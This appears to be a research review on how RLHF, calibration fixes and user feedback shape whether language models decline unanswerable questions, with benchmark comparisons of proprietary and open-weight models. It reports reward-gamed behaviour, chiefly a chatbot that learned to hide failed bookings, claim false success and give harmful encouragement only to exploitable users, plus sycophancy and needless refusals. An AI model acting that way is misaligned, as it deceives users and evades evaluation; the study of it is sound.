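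**PPO-C** leaves the reward model alone and changes how training uses its scores. It removes the stated confidence *s* (from 0 to 1) from the reply, gets a score *r* for what remains, and compares this with a running average *m* of recent scores:

adjusted score = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

If a reply scores one point above average, stating full confidence adds a point and stating no confidence subtracts one. For a reply one point below average, the effects reverse, so the model should learn to express doubt about its weaker replies.

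Leng and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using six sets of questions on topics including mathematics, science and common misconceptions. The table shows averages calculated from their results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without reasoning first. AUROC measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
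|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.43 | 0.55 | 51% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.41 | 0.55 | 54% |
| PPO with requests for confidence, uncorrected rewards | 0.46 | 0.51 | 54% |
| PPO-M | 0.37 | 0.56 | 54% |
| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 54% |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B it lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in nine of twelve comparisons with SFT. This is probably because accuracy rose while stated confidence barely changed. If the model was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 0.41 with 54% accuracy after PPO implies an average stated confidence of about 95%. The same calculation gives 94% after SFT. For Mistral 7B, most changes in ECE were small, with some increases and some decreases.

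The third row of the table is better evidence of harm. In that experiment, a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked the model to state its confidence, but the reward model still had its bias. ECE rose to 0.46, and average confidence must have been close to 100%. AUROC fell almost to chance, as it would if the model gave nearly every answer the same high score. Training with a biased reward model can therefore make stated confidence almost meaningless when the training prompts ask for it.

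PPO-M and PPO-C both reduced ECE while keeping accuracy and scores on tests of general conversation close to those of ordinary PPO. But AUROC stayed around 0.55, so the models mostly learned to state lower confidence and improved little at identifying wrong answers. On Mistral 7B, PPO-M also lowered average ECE, from 0.40 to 0.33, while AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.52. Neither method gives the model feedback on which answers are correct, so it can only learn to be less confident in replies that the reward model scores low.

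The first correction had a larger effect when adapted for DPO. For Mistral 7B answering without reasoning, it lowered average ECE from 0.40 to 0.26 and raised AUROC from 0.55 to 0.61. Further DPO on the same replies without confidence scores lowered ECE only to 0.32 and didn't raise AUROC, so adding the scores seems to have made the model's confidence more informative. All of these tests used answerable questions, and Leng and colleagues didn't measure whether any of the models declined more often.

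### Better refusals without better calibration

Declining and calibration can also change independently. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer using retrieved documents. When all the documents were irrelevant, these models often refused questions they could have answered from memory. For example, a model that can give the end date of the 2022 Winter Olympics from memory may reply "I don't know" when given a passage about bobsledding.

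Zhou, Huang and colleagues tried two kinds of supervised fine-tuning. R-tuning, which teaches a model to say "I don't know" to questions it previously got wrong, made needless refusals more common. In-context fine-tuning adds helpful and irrelevant documents to the training prompts and teaches the model to refuse only when neither its memory nor the documents contain the answer. This made needless refusals less common, but the researchers found that better refusals didn't necessarily bring better calibration or higher accuracy.

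The two can diverge partly because the researchers measured calibration only on questions the model answered. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, so it is overconfident by 20 points. If it learns to refuse half of the questions it got wrong and still states 90% confidence on the rest, 82% of its remaining answers are right and the gap shrinks to 8 points. If it instead refuses 20 questions that it got right, the gap grows to 27.5 points.

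The documents had a large effect on calibration. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B each question 16 times and used agreement between the answers as a measure of confidence. They then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, so lower is better. The score was 0.13 without documents, 0.19 with ten irrelevant ones, and 0.03 when one of the ten was helpful. A model's calibration score therefore depends on the setting and can change a great deal without further training.

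### How to tell new detection from new willingness

To find out what a stage of training changed, researchers could take the model before and after it and test both on the same matched pairs, such as the dog owner's question with and without the weight. A classifier on the hidden states would measure the internal signal, and decline rates on the two versions would give d′ and c. Three outcomes would be easy to interpret:

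| What training changed | Internal signal | d′ of declines | Willingness to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Stronger | Higher | Could go either way |
| Use of an existing signal | Same | Higher | Could go either way |
| Willingness only | Same | Same | Higher |

The signal and the declines can share one scale. If the scores for answerable and unanswerable questions follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC converts to d′ as follows:

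d′ = √2 × z(AUROC).

Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.73 on CREPE, which corresponds to a d′ of 0.87. When Wagner asked the model to check for false premises, its replies had a d′ of only 0.47. Training could therefore nearly double the d′ of the model's replies without improving the internal signal.

Llama 2's d′ on UnknownBench may have risen after chat training because the model learned to make better use of a signal it already had. Ferrando and colleagues' experiments make this explanation plausible, at least for questions about unfamiliar names. Their evidence doesn't extend to questions with missing context, such as the dog owner's, because these need not contain an unfamiliar name to detect.

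Prompting is an easier way to test this. If a base model can tell answerable from unanswerable questions as well as its chat version after seeing a few examples of appropriate refusals, chat training probably taught the model when to use an ability it already had. Yin and colleagues' results suggest this, since worked examples narrowed the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

Classifiers can also mislead. A linear classifier may miss a signal that is present in a more complicated form, so a higher score after training could mean only that the signal became easier to read. The classifier may also pick up topic or wording unless the questions are matched pairs. Erasing the signal and checking whether the model declines less often, as Slobodkin and colleagues did, would show whether the model uses it.

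## What feedback from users adds after release

Paid raters judge a model's replies during training. After release, users react to its replies too, which gives developers a much larger and almost free supply of judgements. Unlike raters, users wrote the questions themselves, which matters when a question is unanswerable because it lacks information. For example, a dog owner who leaves the dog's weight out of a question may know the weight but not have thought to mention it.

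### How reactions become training data

Users can give explicit feedback by pressing thumbs up or thumbs down, or by choosing between two replies shown side by side. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company uses both kinds, along with usage patterns, in A/B tests, which give a small group of users a new version of a model before general release.

An ordinary reward model can be trained on choices between two replies, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to only one. One solution is Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs and makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. Another is to train a reward model that predicts the user's reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues did this at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Meta's chatbot lets users mark a reply with a heart,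 which they do for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers collected a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. They then trained a chat model on this score and the scores from two reward models built from annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

Most users never press a rating button, but their next message often shows what they thought of the reply. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.5% of messages, the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a clarification. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. To make a preference pair, Jin and colleagues had a model revise its original reply using the feedback,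 then treated the revision as the preferred reply. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model directly on 186,000 pieces of feedback from the same collection, without making pairs.

### The companies' case

On its 2023 page introducing GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had used more human feedback, "including feedback submitted by ChatGPT users, to improve GPT‑4's behavior". It also reported that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than GPT-3.5 to give factual responses in internal tests. OpenAI doesn't attribute that gain to user feedback, and it also trained GPT-4 with more data and computing power. The page gives no results for unanswerable questions.

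Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgements may not match what ordinary users care about. Hearts seem to track satisfaction. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that a new user gave hearts to on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in how often users gave hearts.

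This shows that developers can measure and predict user approval, but users can approve of inaccurate answers. For example, a pet owner who is happy with an invented dose may well leave a heart reaction.

### How users vote on refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users see replies from two unnamed models and pick one or call a tie. The models date from before 2025. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier to sort the rest. The classifier was 88% accurate on held-out examples. He calls policy refusals "ethical refusals". "Technical refusals" are replies stating that the model lacks the ability or information to do the task. "Technical disclaimers" are replies that mention such a limit but include an attempted answer.

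| Type of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Technical refusals lost almost three times as often as they won. The Bradley-Terry formula implies that a reward model trained on these votes, excluding ties, would score technical refusals about 1.1 points below the replies they faced. That gap is about nine times the 0.12-point bias against hedges in the comparisons that Zhou and colleagues examined, although a refusal is a much stronger step than a hedge.

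The votes don't show that users dislike *correct* declines. The technical class mixes inability with missing information, so it groups a model that can't open a link with one that points out a gap in the question. The class may also leave out some good declines, because Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" to choose which comparisons to label, and keyword searches tend to miss clarifying questions.

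Pasch also didn't check whether declining was right, so the 13% win rate doesn't show how users respond to correct refusals. Suppose users always reject a refusal when the question has a good answer. If half of the technical refusals were correct, users must have chosen 26% of the correct ones to reach 13% overall, which would mean they usually reject a correct refusal. If only a fifth were correct, users must have chosen 65% of them, which would mean they usually prefer a correct refusal.

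Technical refusals did slightly better when they were closer in meaning to the user's prompt. Their win rate was 2.5 percentage points higher for each additional standard deviation of similarity. This suggests that a reply naming the missing weight would do slightly better than a stock apology.

Refusals seem to matter less in ordinary conversations. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) sampled replies from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before negative feedback as before positive feedback. This is compatible with the Chatbot Arena result, because a refusal there usually appears next to an attempted answer, which makes it look worse. A user who sees only the refusal may leave without replying, so a log of follow-up messages would not record their disappointment.

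### Why correct declines earn little credit

Users always notice a refusal, but they can only mark down a fabrication if they recognise it. As with paid raters, their feedback rewards fabrication if they miss it often enough. Users may miss it more often than raters do, because someone who asks a question with a false premise usually believes the premise, and someone who leaves out a fact often doesn't know that it matters. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* reports that even the people the company pays to compare replies find errors harder to spot as the model improves.

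Timing adds to the problem. People tend to react within moments of reading a reply, but the consequences of a wrong dose come later.

Users are better placed than raters to judge answers to ambiguous questions. Someone who asks for the legal drinking age knows which country they mean and will notice an answer about a different one, whereas a rater would have to guess. User feedback could therefore teach a model to ask which country the user means, even if it teaches little about false premises.

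In Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues found that a reward model based on users' heart reactions sometimes penalised valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them. Filtering such cases out of the training data helped only slightly, and the team relied on the safety reward to make up for the rest. That reward was trained on harmful requests, so it can protect policy refusals but gives a model no reason to ask for missing information, such as a dog's weight.

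The heart model also treats every reply without a heart as a negative example. If the chatbot asks for the dog's weight, the owner will probably type "12 kilos" without leaving a heart, so a good question becomes a negative example. Hearts often come at the end of a conversation, which a clarifying question delays. Both versions of the chatbot that Han and colleagues optimised for hearts ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. This is a change in the wrong direction, but it doesn't prove that the models stopped asking for missing facts, because many of those questions were probably offers of further help.

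In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, users gave hearts to about 0.13% of the more strongly optimised model's replies, compared with 0.10% for the baseline, a 28% increase. Its score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 16%. Training had also made it say goodbye, sometimes when the user wasn't ending the conversation, because messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart.

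### When approval becomes the goal

OpenAI had a similar problem with a much more widely used model. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It started withdrawing the update four days later. The update's changes included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it can favour agreeable replies. A few days before giving this explanation, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

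The thumbs reward may not have been the main cause. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. But user feedback also didn't reveal the problem. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the A/B test seemed to like it.

OpenAI published no results on unanswerable questions for this update. The update would most likely affect how the model handles questions with false premises, since pointing out a false premise means telling users that they are wrong. A model trained to be agreeable might instead accept the premise that a leopard has wings.

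In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used KTO to train Llama 3 8B on user approval for several rounds, with other language models playing the users. In the scenario closest to declining an unanswerable question, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users tended to give negative feedback when the chatbot admitted the error.

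The chatbot learned to hide failed bookings, sometimes by claiming they had succeeded and sometimes by asking for more details as if it hadn't tried yet. It also tried to talk users out of the trip. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but still steered users away from making them. Admitting that a booking failed is much like declining to answer, because in both cases the honest reply disappoints the user and the dishonest one looks fine at first.

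In another scenario, the chatbot acted as a therapist and only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details about them and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A model could conceivably learn to decline selectively in the same way, asking a vet for the dog's weight but inventing a dose for a trusting owner. A benchmark that gives no details about the user would not detect this.

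These experiments show how training on exploitable feedback affects models, but they don't measure how much of this feedback real users give. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour and acknowledge that some of the setups were unrealistic.

### Changes between versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI says that it improves its models with user feedback, but a change between versions is not necessarily an effect of that feedback. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In one test, which used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March but only 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 answered almost all of them both times, with a rise of two percentage points.

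Opinion questions are one kind of unanswerable question, but GPT-4's growing reluctance to answer them may reflect a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognise questions that have no answer. The opinion test had no answerable questions for comparison, and GPT-4 became more reluctant elsewhere too. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its refusals became shorter and gave less explanation. It also became worse at following simple instructions, complying 74% of the time in March and 19% in June when Chen and colleagues told it not to apologise or mention being an AI.

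The study can't show that user feedback caused the change, because OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed between versions. New fine-tuning examples, a stricter policy on opinions or a different safety system could each have caused it. User feedback is also an unlikely explanation for a fall of this size, because users on Chatbot Arena rarely vote for refusals. If anything, training on votes like theirs should have made GPT-4 answer more of the poll questions.

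### Training on follow-up messages

Experiments with public chat logs avoid this problem, because researchers can train a model on user feedback and compare it with the version they started from. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, propose a method that needs neither a reward model nor preference pairs. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the original reply:

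credit for a token = log P(token, given the conversation and the next message) − log P(token, given the conversation).

Training makes tokens with positive credit more likely and those with negative credit less likely. Suppose the model invents a dose for an animal and its owner objects, "I never told you what she weighs." A model given this objection is less likely to name a dose, so the invented dose correctly gets negative credit.

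But the formula can also penalise a good decline. Suppose the model asks how heavy the dog is, and the owner replies "12 kilos". A model that has already seen the weight is unlikely to ask for it. If seeing it cuts the probability of asking from 60% to 5%, the question gets a total credit of log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5. Training would then discourage the question because the owner answered it.

Rewriting replies carries a similar risk. If the model invents a dose of 100 milligrams and the owner then says the weight is 12 kilos, the rewritten reply will give 60 milligrams. Training on this preference pair rewards the reply "60 milligrams" to a question that didn't include the weight, which teaches the model to guess. Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the original, but a confident, precise dose would probably pass.

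*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) uses a filter that should help. The filter keeps only feedback that would apply to every future user who asked the same question. A request to make a pasta recipe vegan fails this test, and so would feedback that gives the weight of one user's dog. About 48% of the extracted feedback passed.

Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' follow-up messages. Liu, Zhang and Choi fine-tuned Vicuna 7B on replies that GPT-4o-mini had written, either from scratch or in response to users' complaints in WildChat. Using the complaints raised the score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, from 6.4 to 6.9 out of 10, but lowered the score on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, from 28 to 23. The researchers suggest that learning to infer what users left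 unsaid may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. This habit would also be harmful when a question lacks a fact that nobody can infer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the judging models used in such comparisons overlook real improvements. In their tests on real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem a user had raised 89% of the time with the feedback and 70% without it. When only the reply written with feedback had fixed the problem, a stronger Gemini model preferred that reply just 34% of the time. These figures are rough because the automatic labels for whether a reply had fixed the problem agreed poorly with human labels on real conversations. Agreement was good on errors the researchers had planted, but the judge still chose the corrected reply only 55% of the time. A judge that overlooks a missing weight could likewise mark down a reply with a request for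 it.

None of this settles whether user feedback makes models better at declining unanswerable questions. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations and tested them before and after on instruction following, mathematics, coding, writing and knowledge. Most scores rose slightly or stayed the same, but none of the tests was designed to measure how models handle unanswerable questions. A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured this before and after models learned from user feedback. Such a test should be easy to run, because two of the four models were OLMo 3 7B after SFT and after DPO, the stages at which Becker and colleagues counted refusals. Researchers could give matched pairs of questions to each model before and after it learned from users.

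## Comparisons of proprietary and open-weight models

Some proprietary models have declined unanswerable questions better than open-weight ones. Their owners can pay for more preference training and collect feedback from far more users. That feedback may explain the difference, but comparing finished models doesn't establish that it does, and outsiders can't test a proprietary model before and after it learns from its users.

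We can only conclude from comparing proprietary and open-weight models that preference training helps models decline unanswerable questions if the proprietary models are better at declining, they had more feedback, and no other difference between the groups can explain the result. Benchmarks disagree on whether proprietary models are better at declining.

### UnknownBench's proprietary models

The inference looks most plausible on UnknownBench, a 2023 benchmark by Liu and colleagues. Three of the four proprietary models tested told answerable questions from unanswerable ones better than every open-weight model did. In the table, accuracy is the share of ordinary search queries that a model answered correctly.

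| Model | Weights | Answerable declined | Unanswerable declined | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Proprietary | 12.1% | 65.1% | 1.56 | 0.39 | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | Proprietary | 8.7% | 51.7% | 1.40 | 0.66 | 48% |
| Claude 2 | Proprietary | 8.1% | 43.1% | 1.22 | 0.79 | 37% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Open | 17.5% | 53.8% | 1.03 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Open | 9.4% | 25.1% | 0.65 | 0.99 | 46% |
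| Chat-Bison | Proprietary | 11.1% | 27.5% | 0.62 | 0.91 | 39% |

The exception is Chat-Bison, a proprietary model from Google, which did no better than the Llama 2 chat models.

Mistral 7B Instruct is also a problem for the inference, because it seems to have had no preference training. The raw difference between its two decline rates was 36 points, slightly larger than Claude 2's 35. Claude 2 did better on d′, but on both measures Mistral did much better than the Llama 2 chat models, which had been trained with RLHF.

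Size doesn't obviously explain why the top three models did better. The Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters had almost the same d′ (0.62, 0.61 and 0.65), although the largest answered 46% of the search queries correctly and the smallest 33%. Claude 2 answered fewer queries correctly than the largest Llama but was much better at choosing what to decline.

### AbstentionBench's ranking

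In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues found no clear divide between proprietary and open-weight models on AbstentionBench. The two best models were Qwen 2.5 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the proprietary GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also ranked high, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, came close to them.

The models' ranking changed from one dataset to the next. For example, o1 beat GPT-4o on two sets of questions with false premises but not overall. Results within the same benchmark ranged from near-perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost no declines on a set of medical questions. Size again made little difference, as Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average.

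The ranking uses recall, so some of the results may reflect how readily a model declines. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, also graded its own replies, and the researchers had checked its verdicts only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. AbstentionBench shows no gap between proprietary and open-weight models, but because the two benchmarks use different questions, their results don't show that open-weight models caught up between 2023 and 2025.

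### AgentAbstain

*AgentAbstain*, the 2026 benchmark of matched tasks by Liu and colleagues (a different team from UnknownBench's), offers a more careful comparison. It tested 17 models, ranging from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to leading models from spring 2026. The models acted as agents in 42 simulated environments, with tools for jobs such as handling email, files and flight bookings.

Each of the 263 pairs consists of a task the agent should carry out and a version with one change that should make it refuse or ask a question. In one pair, a user wants the ticket from the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291. The second version omits the booking code, and the inbox contains several plausible emails. If a task involves changing something, such as sending a message, the agent must both refrain from the action and tell the user about the problem to pass the second version.

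The 11 proprietary models correctly declined 62.4% of the tasks they should have declined, and the 6 open-weight models 53.1% (p = 0.037). The two groups did almost equally well on the tasks they should have carried out (81.2% and 79.6%). Proprietary models handled both versions correctly in 48.1% of pairs and open-weight models in 41.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.098). These tests treat every model as independent, but the proprietary models came from only three companies, and OpenAI made six of them.

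Grouping the models by developer shows how uneven the proprietary lead is:

| Developer | Models | Average d′ | Range of d′ | Average c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1.77 | 1.49–2.06 | 0.70 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 1.61 | 1.46–1.73 | 0.20 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 1.32 | 0.99–1.78 | 0.25 |
| Open-weight developers | 6 | 1.32 | 1.27–1.44 | 0.51 |

OpenAI's proprietary models were no better on average than the open-weight models at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 had the three lowest d′ values of all 17 models. Yet OpenAI has said publicly that it trains on feedback from ChatGPT users, so its models should be among the best if such training improves discrimination. OpenAI's open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, had a d′ of 1.33, close to GPT-5's 1.39.

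Roughly 70% of the gap between the groups reflects the open-weight models' greater readiness to act, and the rest reflects their weaker discrimination. The proprietary models had an average d′ of 1.48 and an average c of 0.32, compared with 1.32 and 0.51 for the open-weight models. At those averages, the proprietary models would decline about 66% of the tasks they should decline, and the open-weight models about 56%. These rates are slightly higher than the ones above because they count only what the agent told the user. If the open-weight models kept their d′ but had the proprietary models' c, they would decline about 63%, which would close about 7 points of the 10-point gap.

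The scoring rule also contributes to the gap, because it counts stopping without telling the user why as a failure, and open-weight agents did this more often. If these silent stops counted as declines, the averages would be about 79% for proprietary models and 75% for open-weight ones, and the gap would shrink from 9 points to 3. A silent stop is a poor way to decline, because the user doesn't learn what is wrong, but it does less harm than going ahead.

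The gap also depends on the type of problem. The next table gives the share of pairs in which models handled both versions correctly. (The paper labels these figures as results for declining alone, but they match its results for whole pairs.)

| Reason to decline | Proprietary | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary tool keeps failing | 61.8% | 44.1% |
| The agent discovers a risk while working | 60.8% | 45.8% |
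| The action is irreversible and high-stakes | 41.3% | 27.5% |
| The instructions contradict each other | 36.5% | 27.6% |
| The evidence conflicts | 28.5% | 26.1% |
| A necessary tool is absent | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| The request omits a necessary detail | 51.1% | 50.8% |
| The request is ambiguous | 37.2% | 42.2% |

The dog owner's question belongs in the seventh row, where the two groups are equal. The open-weight models did slightly better on ambiguous requests, but the difference was not significant. The largest gaps are in tasks that have no close equivalent in ordinary question answering. One task is to permanently delete every file in a folder, which the agent could do. Refusing or asking for confirmation there is closer to caution about harm than to recognising an unanswerable question.

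Open-weight models sometimes failed to decline because they never encountered the problem. In tasks where the problem appears only in a tool's output, they finished without reaching it in 14% of runs on average, compared with 5% for proprietary models. Proprietary models declined correctly in 68% of all runs of these tasks, and open-weight models in 53%. In runs where the agent saw the problem before acting, the rates were about 73% and 62%. Differences in how thoroughly the agents use their tools therefore explain part of the gap.

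Another possible explanation is the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. In the main comparison, all six open-weight models used a harness called OpenClaw, while the proprietary models used their developers' own. The researchers then swapped harnesses for four models:

| Model | Declined correctly, original harness | Declined correctly, swapped harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 92.2% |
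| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 58.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 52.1% | 58.1% |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 62.1% | 60.8% |

The OpenClaw harness can't be making every model decline less often, because Opus 4.7 declined more often when using it. The harness still affects individual results, and only two of the six open-weight models were tested a second time.

The researchers ran each task only once in the main comparison, but ran the whole benchmark two more times for GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.5. Kimi's result changed between runs on 37% of the tasks it should have declined, and GPT-5.5's on 16%. Their average rates of correctly declining changed much less, by about five percentage points for Kimi and three for GPT-5.5. Random variation could therefore change the ranking of models with similar scores, but is less likely to explain a difference between group averages.

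### Guessing rates in 2026

The newest models have been tested on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. All of the questions have answers, so the benchmark measures what models do when they reach the limits of their own knowledge, which is a different skill from declining unanswerable questions.

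Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. The company also publishes what it calls the hallucination rate, which is easier to understand as a guessing rate:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + declines).

A model that declined every question would have a perfect guessing rate of 0%, but its accuracy and net score would also be zero.

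In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest guessing rate, at 4%. In November, the company reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. The published scores imply an even higher rate for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. It answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, which is roughly 69% of the 32% it didn't get right.

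All three models are proprietary and come from companies with very large numbers of users. If access to user feedback were the main influence on guessing, the models should guess at more similar rates.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model on the list, so its high guessing rate doesn't make it a poor source of facts. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on only 11% and had the highest net score, 54. Together, these figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly. It gave fewer correct answers than Fable 5.1 but far fewer wrong ones.

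The guessing rate also falls when a model simply declines more questions, even if it is no better at choosing which to decline. Suppose a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, answers 20 wrongly and declines 20. Its guessing rate is 50%. If it then declines half of the questions it got right and half of those it got wrong, it will have 30 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 60 declines. Its guessing rate falls to 14%, but the loss of right answers lowers its net score from 40 to 20.

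This helps explain a strange result from September 2026, when MiniCPM5-1B, an open-weight model with only about a billion parameters, had the lowest guessing rate, 1%, on the version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* then in use. A model that small can answer few obscure questions correctly, so its low rate mainly shows that it rarely attempts the ones it can't.

Larger open-weight models are a better comparison. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) placed the leading ones within three to six points of the leading proprietary models on the company's index of general ability. The table shows guessing rates from that spring and summer on the benchmark's first version. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so these rates aren't comparable with the autumn ones.

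| Model | Weights | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | Proprietary | 17% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Open | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 36% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 39% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Proprietary | 51% |
| Kimi K3 | Not yet released in July 2026 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra's predecessor | Proprietary | 92% |

Proprietary and open-weight models overlap almost completely in how often they guess. On the April leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, only two versions of xAI's Grok 4.20 guessed less than MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model from Xiaomi. The proprietary models' advantage was clearer in accuracy. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, the most on that leaderboard, while Kimi K2.6, one of the two top open-weight models on the general index, answered 33% correctly.

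Guessing rates can differ more between successive models from one company than between proprietary and open-weight models as groups. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the guessing rate of Moonshot's models fell from 65% with Kimi K2.5 to 39% with Kimi K2.6. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Kimi K3 was more accurate than K2.6 (46% against 33%) but guessed more often, at 51%. The rate for OpenAI's models fell from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The total amount of user feedback a company has collected only grows, so that amount alone can't explain why guessing rates rise as well as fall.

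### Other differences between the groups

Much of this variation could come from choices unrelated to the amount of feedback. Instructions are the easiest of these to test. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues added a short policy to each task's standing instructions, telling the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and possible, and to refuse or ask if it wasn't. They wrote the policy knowing which problems the benchmark contained.

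| Model | Declined correctly | Acted correctly | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 43% → 67% | 87% → 88% | 1.32 → 1.80 | 0.76 → 0.40 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% → 75% | 92% → 85% | 1.49 → 1.90 | 0.85 → 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79% → 93% | 76% → 56% | 1.73 → 1.77 | 0.01 → −0.65 |

The policy raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate of correct declining by 24 points, more than twice the gap between the proprietary and open-weight groups. Its d′ also rose above what every proprietary model except Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored without the policy in the main comparison. For Opus 4.7, which already declined readily, the policy mostly caused needless refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues also found on AbstentionBench that a prompt describing when to decline made models decline more unanswerable questions, with little loss of precision.

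Companies that run proprietary models can use hidden instructions or filters to make their services decline unanswerable questions. They can also train the models to do this with a few well-chosen supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. A benchmark that tests only the finished service can't distinguish the effects of these methods from the effect of user feedback.

Age is another confound. GPT-4o, the oldest model in AgentAbstain, had the lowest d′. Removing it would raise the proprietary average from 1.48 to 1.53, so the size of the gap depends partly on which older models the researchers include. But newer models don't always discriminate better. From DeepSeek V3.2 to V4 Pro, d′ rose only from 1.27 to 1.32, while c rose from 0.49 to 0.76, so the newer model was more willing to act but hardly better at telling when it should. The researchers suggest that rewarding action in training would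 produce this pattern.

Differences in scale are harder to rule out. The results for Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 suggest that adding parameters does little by itself, but those comparisons hold the training recipe roughly constant. Proprietary developers may also have better data, more computing power and more staff to study their models' mistakes. Any of these could make a model better at declining unanswerable questions, and developers with many users tend to have them.

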